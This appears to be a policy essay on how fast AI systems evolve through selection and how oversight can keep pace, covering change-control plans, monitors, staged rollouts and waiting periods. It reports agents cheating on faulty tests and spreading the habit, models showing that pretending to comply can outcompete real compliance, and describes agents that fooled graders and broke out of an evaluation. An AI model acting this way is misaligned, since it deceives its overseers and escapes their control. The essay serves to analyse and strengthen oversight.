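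With monthly retraining, the plan allows twelve updates a year, while consecutive 90-day reviews would allow four. The regulator reviews only once, before the first cycle, so its speed no longer limits the pace of updates.

To address slow drift, the FDA's guidance also asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the changes, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes. Considering them together would guard against the mistake behind the flattering version of GPT-4o, whose changes each looked beneficial on their own.

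But the protocol can test only for faults that someone has thought of. None of OpenAI's tests before launch tracked sycophancy, so the update would have passed a plan built on those tests. The stroke program is also much easier to test than a chat assistant, because it does one task and doctors can establish which patients had a stroke. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask ChatGPT to do, or the right response to each request.

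Advance approval might work better for individual parts of a chat assistant. A plan could set a minimum thinking time for ChatGPT's Extended setting and require an automatic check before any change goes live. That check would have blocked the mistake that lasted 25 days in early 2026. Similar limits could cover how often a safety filter refuses harmless questions, or which model receives conversations about distress.

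Automated search is harder to fit into such a plan, because it is meant to find changes that nobody listed. A regulator could approve the test without specifying the changes. The test would then have to be completely inaccessible to the agents, unlike the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent removed the test's markers.

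## Who does the selecting, and can anyone stop it?

An overseer who approves a test in advance gives up the chance to refuse the individual changes that pass it. Refusals in every cycle can hold back a fault however short the cycles are, which a correction a month later can't do.

In the refund example, each cycle multiplies the odds of a team using the faulty prompt by 1.105. Suppose head office checks a random tenth of the 1,000 teams in every cycle and removes the prompt wherever it finds it. This multiplies the odds by about 0.9. The combined effect is 1.105 × 0.9, or about 0.995, so the prompt slowly becomes less common, whether a cycle lasts a week or two hours. But head office has to check 100 teams a day with daily cycles and 1,200 a day with two-hour cycles.

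Removing copies of the prompt works only if head office sees every cycle, recognises the prompt and controls the library. If one team words the prompt so that the checkers never recognise it, that version reaches half of the teams in 69 cycles, however many undisguised copies the checkers remove. Much of the debate about evolving AI is over whether developers can find and remove every unwanted version or whether some will escape them.

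### The debate from 1991 to 2026

Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted in *Artificial Life* that within 50 to 100 years people would design organisms that reproduce and then evolve into something else. They expected this evolution to be extremely fast because the organisms' reproduction would be partly under conscious control.

Farmer and Belin's example was the computer virus. Random changes to a virus's code almost always broke it, so viruses evolved mainly through programmers rewriting them, but people didn't control the copying. In the autumn of 1988, they recount, one such program brought computers at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill.

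Hendrycks adds a reason people might give up their veto. In his fictional scenario, companies check their AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they stop checking to save money. They give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and competitors who refuse to do the same fall behind. Hendrycks also expects competition to favour worse-behaved systems. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better.

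The evidence on company lifetimes weakens one part of this argument, because competition replaces less productive companies only slowly. But a company can stop checking without pressure from a rival, because the checks cost money and haven't found anything lately.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks has shown only that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. Those conditions also cover farm animals, which people bred to be docile. AI development is even further than breeding from evolution in the wild, because engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, make large leaps and borrow ideas from other lineages. Above all, engineers choose the selection criteria. If this is right, faster cycles would only produce obedient systems sooner. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be a grave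 danger if it went "feral", meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

Farmer and Belin thought conscious direction would make artificial evolution fast, and Boudry and Friederich think it makes AI evolution safer. Both can be true if the people directing the evolution can tell good variants from bad ones.

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish the breeder scenario, where people control reproduction, from the ecosystem scenario, where nobody does. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. It produced parasites, and then parasites of parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

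The researchers raise two objections to the comparison with farm breeding. First, breeders selected cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, traits that didn't affect the farmer's control. AI companies select for cognitive ability, and people control other species because they have more of it. Second, any incomplete control over an evolving system strongly selects for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

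The refund example suggests that this standard is stricter than necessary. Head office missed nine in ten copies and still succeeded because it missed them at random. Imperfect control selects for evasion when some variants are harder to catch than others and pass that trait on.

Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He had already argued at greater length, in the blog post *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that developers still decide what is copied. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving towards an ecosystem, but people chose its programming benchmarks, and an agent's offspring depended on its scores on them. Boudry borrows a line from a conversation with Claude to compare the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotic pressure.

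Thousands of users copy and alter open-weight models, which to Müller and colleagues looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry sees many breeders, as there have always been for dogs and crops, and thinks their differing tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish. Some breeders will want harmful systems, but in that case the harm comes from people's intentions.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that if an AI did go feral, attempts to eradicate it would favour the versions that are hardest to destroy. He writes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe.

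In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues repeat that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. They also describe how one scenario could lead to the other, if a deceptive system gains leverage over people and uses it to start copying itself. They cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and another in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think discussions of timing should be cautious when the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

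Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution also causes harm, such as deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He adds that dog breeders also judged only by outward traits for thousands of years. But a breeder could live with a dog for a year or more before breeding from it, while outside evaluators often get about a week with a new model.

He also argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on it. But a trait can spread even if the model gains nothing from it, as shortcuts the model didn't mention did in Google's small training run. People set the criteria in that run, as Boudry says, but the model met them without doing what people wanted.

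The two sides are closer on policy than on risk. Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Five properties of an evolutionary loop

A ban would need a definition. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until somebody can measure it. They propose checking whether a system, including the software around the model, has five properties:

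1. It creates new copies or instances of itself autonomously.
2. Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has a way of producing variants, such as rewriting its instructions or further training.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, benchmarks, market success or evading detection.
5. It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a company's workflow.

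Rana and Singh summarise the question as "Can this system become a lineage?" The table applies their test to three kinds of system.

| Property | Pipeline for releasing models | A/B testing platform | Network of agents with shared memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous copying | No, people decide which version to release | Partly, software shows a new version to more users | Yes, if agents can start other agents |
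| Inheritance | Yes, through further training and reused data | Yes, each winner becomes the next control | Yes, agents read what earlier agents stored |
| Variation | Yes, from engineers and training | Yes, from engineers | Yes, agents write new notes and tools |
| Selection | Yes, by benchmarks, usage and revenue | Yes, by engagement metrics | Yes, if agents reuse whatever worked |
| Access to surroundings | Little before release | Only through what users see | Often, through browsers and other software |

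The release pipeline has three of the five properties, and the A/B platform has three and a half. Only the network can have all five. If it does, no step in the loop has to wait for a person. The Darwin Gödel Machine had the first four, but its researchers kept it isolated.

A system can drift even without all of these properties. OpenAI's release process produced the flattering version of GPT-4o, and people at Facebook chose the goal that rewarded angry posts. An overseer can intervene where a property is missing, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o because it controlled the copies. In a network of agents, a habit can spread through the agents' memories while every agent keeps running the same approved model.

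### Cheating that spreads without a release

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether this happens. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

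Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open-weight ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

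Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. That is a rise of about 0.4 in log-odds per round, four times the advantage of the refund prompt. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap may come from problems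 that tempted whole neighbourhoods, but the team experiments, which changed only what agents saw, show that exposure itself matters.

Warnings worked if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30. In the team experiments, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about one that had already been accepted. An overseer here would have to react before the automatic check accepts a submission.

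The habit of cheating didn't last well, though. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, against 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Inheritance, the second of Rana and Singh's properties, was therefore weak. A system that stored whole solutions in its memory might pass on more.

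Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, though this wasn't always necessary. In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

People wrote the rule against cheating and also set up the check that accepted the cheats. They controlled the model and the tasks, but nobody controlled what one agent copied from another. The networks are therefore hard to place in either scenario.

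### When penalties favour pretending

Developers could respond by punishing bad systems harder. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao examine when that works. People judge each AI system and reduce the copying of any they consider self-directed, meaning that it uses its resources only to spread itself. The judges are wrong with probability ε. The penalty π is the share of copies that a condemned system loses, and c is the share that a compliant system gives up by doing useful work for people. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the growth of each type per generation is

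self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π

compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)

pretending to comply: 1 − c_D

escaping human control: 1 − c_E

where c_D and c_E are the costs of pretending and of escaping. Neither of these last two types ever pays the penalty. The table uses the paper's example, in which the judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time, complying costs 10 per cent of copies, pretending costs 15 and escaping costs 20.

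| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter systems from pretending to comply. If the penalty is stronger, judges' mistakes harm compliant systems so much that pretending becomes the safer strategy.

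Reducing the judges' errors helps compliance more than harsher punishment does. If the judges were wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, compliance would spread fastest at any penalty above about 11 per cent, including a total ban on copying. But if pretending to comply slows copying no more than complying does, no penalty makes compliance spread fastest. Imperfect control therefore selects for evasion under some conditions, which depend on how much fooling the judges slows copying.

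How quickly this matters depends on how long a generation takes. At the 90 per cent penalty, pretending systems that start as one in a hundred need about 124 generations to become as common as compliant ones. That takes 62 years if a generation is half a year, as it is for large models, and ten days if it is two hours.

The paper cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. This shows that agents can fool a grader and get out of their evaluation environment, but it isn't evidence that selection favoured those agents, since they all came from one evaluation.

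### When the controls end

Even a well-chosen penalty works only while people enforce it. Control changes how common each type of system is, but not which type grows fastest once enforcement stops. If fully compliant systems make 5 per cent fewer copies per generation than self-directed ones, and people no longer penalise or favour either type, the ratio of fully compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. With two-hour generations, that takes about four days.

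Lo and Zhao find one way that compliance could stay worthwhile without penalties. When systems that share a model or a data centre all fail together, people could repair the helpful ones first. This works only if people can recognise which systems are helpful and AI systems don't learn to repair themselves. Checking which systems are helpful also takes effort, and since everyone benefits from AI that behaves well, each person has a reason to leave the checking to somebody else.

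The decline in helpful behaviour can be hard to see at first. In three simulated cases, the average system still chose the helpful action at least 87 per cent of the time throughout the first 50 generations after control ended. In the long run, that share fell to 48, 38 and 20 per cent. In this model, people survive alongside a growing AI population only if the share is at least a third. In the third case, people who checked early would have seen mostly helpful behaviour, even though the AI population would eventually eliminate them.

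## Can oversight be made faster, or selection slower?

In Lo and Zhao's simulation, the decline begins when people stop enforcing their controls. Overseers who keep enforcing them can improve their position by shortening their reaction time (R), lengthening the cycle (T), weakening selection (s), or reducing the number of people one cycle reaches. The first three changes lower the ratio sR/T, which determined how far the refund prompt spread. The fourth limits how many people a fault can harm.

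### Automatic stops

The fastest responses are automatic. Automatic stop rules in large companies' A/B tests can act about every 15 minutes, while the furniture shop needed 19 hours just to reach the manager who could approve its rollback.

Such frequent checks cause false alarms. If a change has no effect, ten checks at the 5 per cent standard have about a 19 per cent chance of raising at least one, and a hundred checks have about a 37 per cent chance. Companies can correct for this with stricter checks. With ten checks, a standard of about 1 per cent for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. But a real fault must then be larger, or last longer, before the rule stops it.

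Stock exchanges have long experience with such rules. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator jointly found that at 2:32 a fund company's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a speed that depended on trading volume, not price. Fast trading programs bought and sold the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 2:45 the Chicago exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

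Individual shares had no such protection. More than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled them. A halt of the whole market required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent.

From June 2010, the exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this rule with a band around each share's recent average price, and lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index. These pauses are known as circuit breakers.

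Trading halts have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, the exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC staff's count, and traders struggled to price funds while some of the shares in them weren't trading. In March 2020, the whole market halted four times in ten days. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

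China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended it for the day. On the fourth day, trading ended within half an hour of opening. The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them. The economist Hui Chen and three colleagues later derived the same effect from a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*.

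A share price is public and changes by the second, so a computer can decide when to stop trading. Few AI faults can be tracked with a number like that. The magnet effect may still carry over to AI. Traders have to anticipate a threshold to react to it, but selection can push systems toward one without any foresight. If only the variants that stay just inside a threshold survive, later versions will tend to stay just inside it too.

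### Monitors for AI agents

The nearest thing to a circuit breaker for an AI agent is a monitor, a program that reads what the agent does and can raise an alarm or halt it. OpenAI tightened its controls after its models entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Isolated environments had not been enough to contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Training takes place offline, and work halts automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

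A fast switch shortens only one of the five steps in reaction time. In the incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, most of the delay came after a person began reviewing the alarm.

A monitor that halts agents by itself would remove the delay, but it has to be very accurate. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 90 harmful runs and 9,999 harmless ones, so it would halt about 111 harmless runs for each harmful one.

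Internet access is a good trigger when a model is in a sealed environment, because the model has no legitimate reason to be online. The trigger doesn't work when the task requires the internet. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions on real systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

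For less clear-cut behaviour, monitors often rely on models' written reasoning, which may be becoming a worse source. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

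### Reaching fewer people at first

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and expands that share in steps if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the video app has 10 million daily users and releases a new version to 1, 5, 25 and then 100 per cent of them on successive days. If the version has a fault that the team recognises after three days, exposure to it will total 3.1 million user-days, compared with 30 million after a full launch.

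That tenfold saving assumes that the team needs three days in either case. Suppose instead that one affected user in 10,000 complains each day, and the team acts once it has 500 complaints. A response then always requires 5 million user-days of exposure. A full launch produces 500 complaints in half a day. The staged rollout produces only 310 in its first three days and reaches 500 on the fourth, a few hours after everyone has received the fault. Total exposure is the same under the staged rollout, but the team takes about six times as long to act.

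Staging saves more if the app assigns users at random and compares the two groups' complaint rates instead of waiting for a fixed number of complaints. The app can also hold each step for longer. Neither change helps much with a harm that is rare or takes six months to appear. A fault that affects one user in a million each day would probably not show up on the first day among 100,000 people.

A company can also release a model first to users it trusts. Because of security concerns, the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to give customers access to GPT-5.6 one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Starting with trusted users limits misuse, but it provides poor evidence about drift because the first customers differ from later ones.

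Staged rollouts that overlap also make diagnosis harder, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

### Weakening selection

An AI company can weaken selection by making its choice of system depend less on small differences in score, as farmers weaken selection for resistance by keeping refuges for susceptible insects.

Suppose the video app tests ten rankings, and their measured gains follow a bell curve. The best of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the company instead picks one at random from the best five, the average is 0.74. Selection then favors any bad habit that tends to accompany a high score about half as strongly, but the same is true of any real improvement. Picking at random makes sense when the score is a poor guide to what the company wants, or when the differences among the best five are mostly luck.

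Selection can sometimes be weakened without hurting results. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when lower-scoring agents could also be parents, and activity on Facebook did not fall when the company stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts.

### Waiting before the next cycle

The proposals to lengthen cycles come mainly from people who build AI. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The aim is to give governments and companies the option to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. The letter doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

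Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, models were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

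*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. During the waiting period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

Anthropic took two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No safety incident prompted the delay, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

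A company that waits before using a new model loses less progress than the length of the wait suggests, because its research continues with the previous model. If each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the last, then during a 60-day wait researchers work at four-fifths of the speed they could have had, so they lose 12 days of progress with every new model. With a 14-day wait, they lose about three days.

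The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model of this process. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

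| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
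| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, and he calls the figures for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. Those figures are also based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All the estimates depend on one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

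Even so, 126 days is about a third of the shortest extension Amodei hoped for. The mathematician Häggström made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If there are six more generations of Claude before the point of no return, and research stops completely during each 14-day wait, the waits add 84 days. He called the offer hopelessly inadequate.

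These estimates measure only how long the waits postpone powerful AI. A wait also gives overseers time to examine a model before it influences its successor. A 14-day wait would cover half of the testing time that the EU's code of practice recommends, and a 60-day wait would more than cover it. Neither would have been long enough for METR to reach its verdict on Anthropic's July models.

The wait also restricts only new models, not changes to the scaffolds around existing ones. AIDE² made large gains by rewriting the scaffold around a cheap existing model. At its usual pace, it could propose about 177 more rewrites in a 14-day wait.

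### Rivals, small companies and delayed benefits

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, called a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company delays, its rivals may not wait, which is also why he wants a law. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The later circuit breakers applied to all American exchanges at once.

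An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Häggström thinks that a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

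Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and the makers of small custom models can't. In reply, VandeHei and Allen note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. Sacks's objection also seems not to apply to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater abilities. It is stronger against mandatory audits, which could be expensive for a new company trying to build a frontier model.

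In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation but opposes letting the industry police itself, and points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it. A law enforced by an independent agency would address this concern better than a 14-day promise that Anthropic can change at any time.

Waiting also postpones benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How much people lose from a delay depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but also more prone to unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Users got GPT-6.2 Astra a few weeks after the cancelled model had been due. People would lose far more from the delay of several years that Lifland wants, but he accepts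 that loss because he thinks the risk is far larger.

Finally, a waiting period can delay repairs. If every change had to wait 14 days, Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug would have lasted until 24 April 2026 instead of 10 April. Amodei's waiting period avoids this because it covers only research on future models' abilities. A broader rule would need an exception for urgent fixes, especially rollbacks, which return users to a version whose faults people already know.

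### When slower releases make faults harder to trace

A company that releases half as often may put twice as many changes in each release. Suppose one change in fifty contains a fault. The furniture shop, which releases one change a week, has a 2 per cent chance of a fault in each release. Its rival, which releases 26 changes every half-year, has a 41 per cent chance of at least one fault and a 9 per cent chance of two or more. Undoing half the changes at a time finds a single fault quickly, but it can fail when there are two, because complaints may continue whichever half the rival undoes.

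Some faults come from a combination of changes, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A release with 26 changes contains 325 pairs that might interact. If a fault appears right after the furniture shop's latest change, that change is probably one of the pair, which leaves at most 25 possible pairs.

A large release is also harder to reverse, because a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one. The furniture shop hesitated to lose one correction to its delivery dates, and its rival could lose 25 useful changes. However, the total effect of a large release is easier to detect than a series of small steps.

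Releasing less often also gives outsiders fewer versions to examine, while the company may keep selecting just as fast. In the 56 days between recent Claude Opus releases, a search running at the pace of AIDE² could propose about 700 rewrites. If the company doubled the gap between releases and kept the search running, outsiders would see half as many versions, each released after about 1,400 proposed rewrites. To give overseers more time, the company would have to slow the search or let them test unreleased versions.
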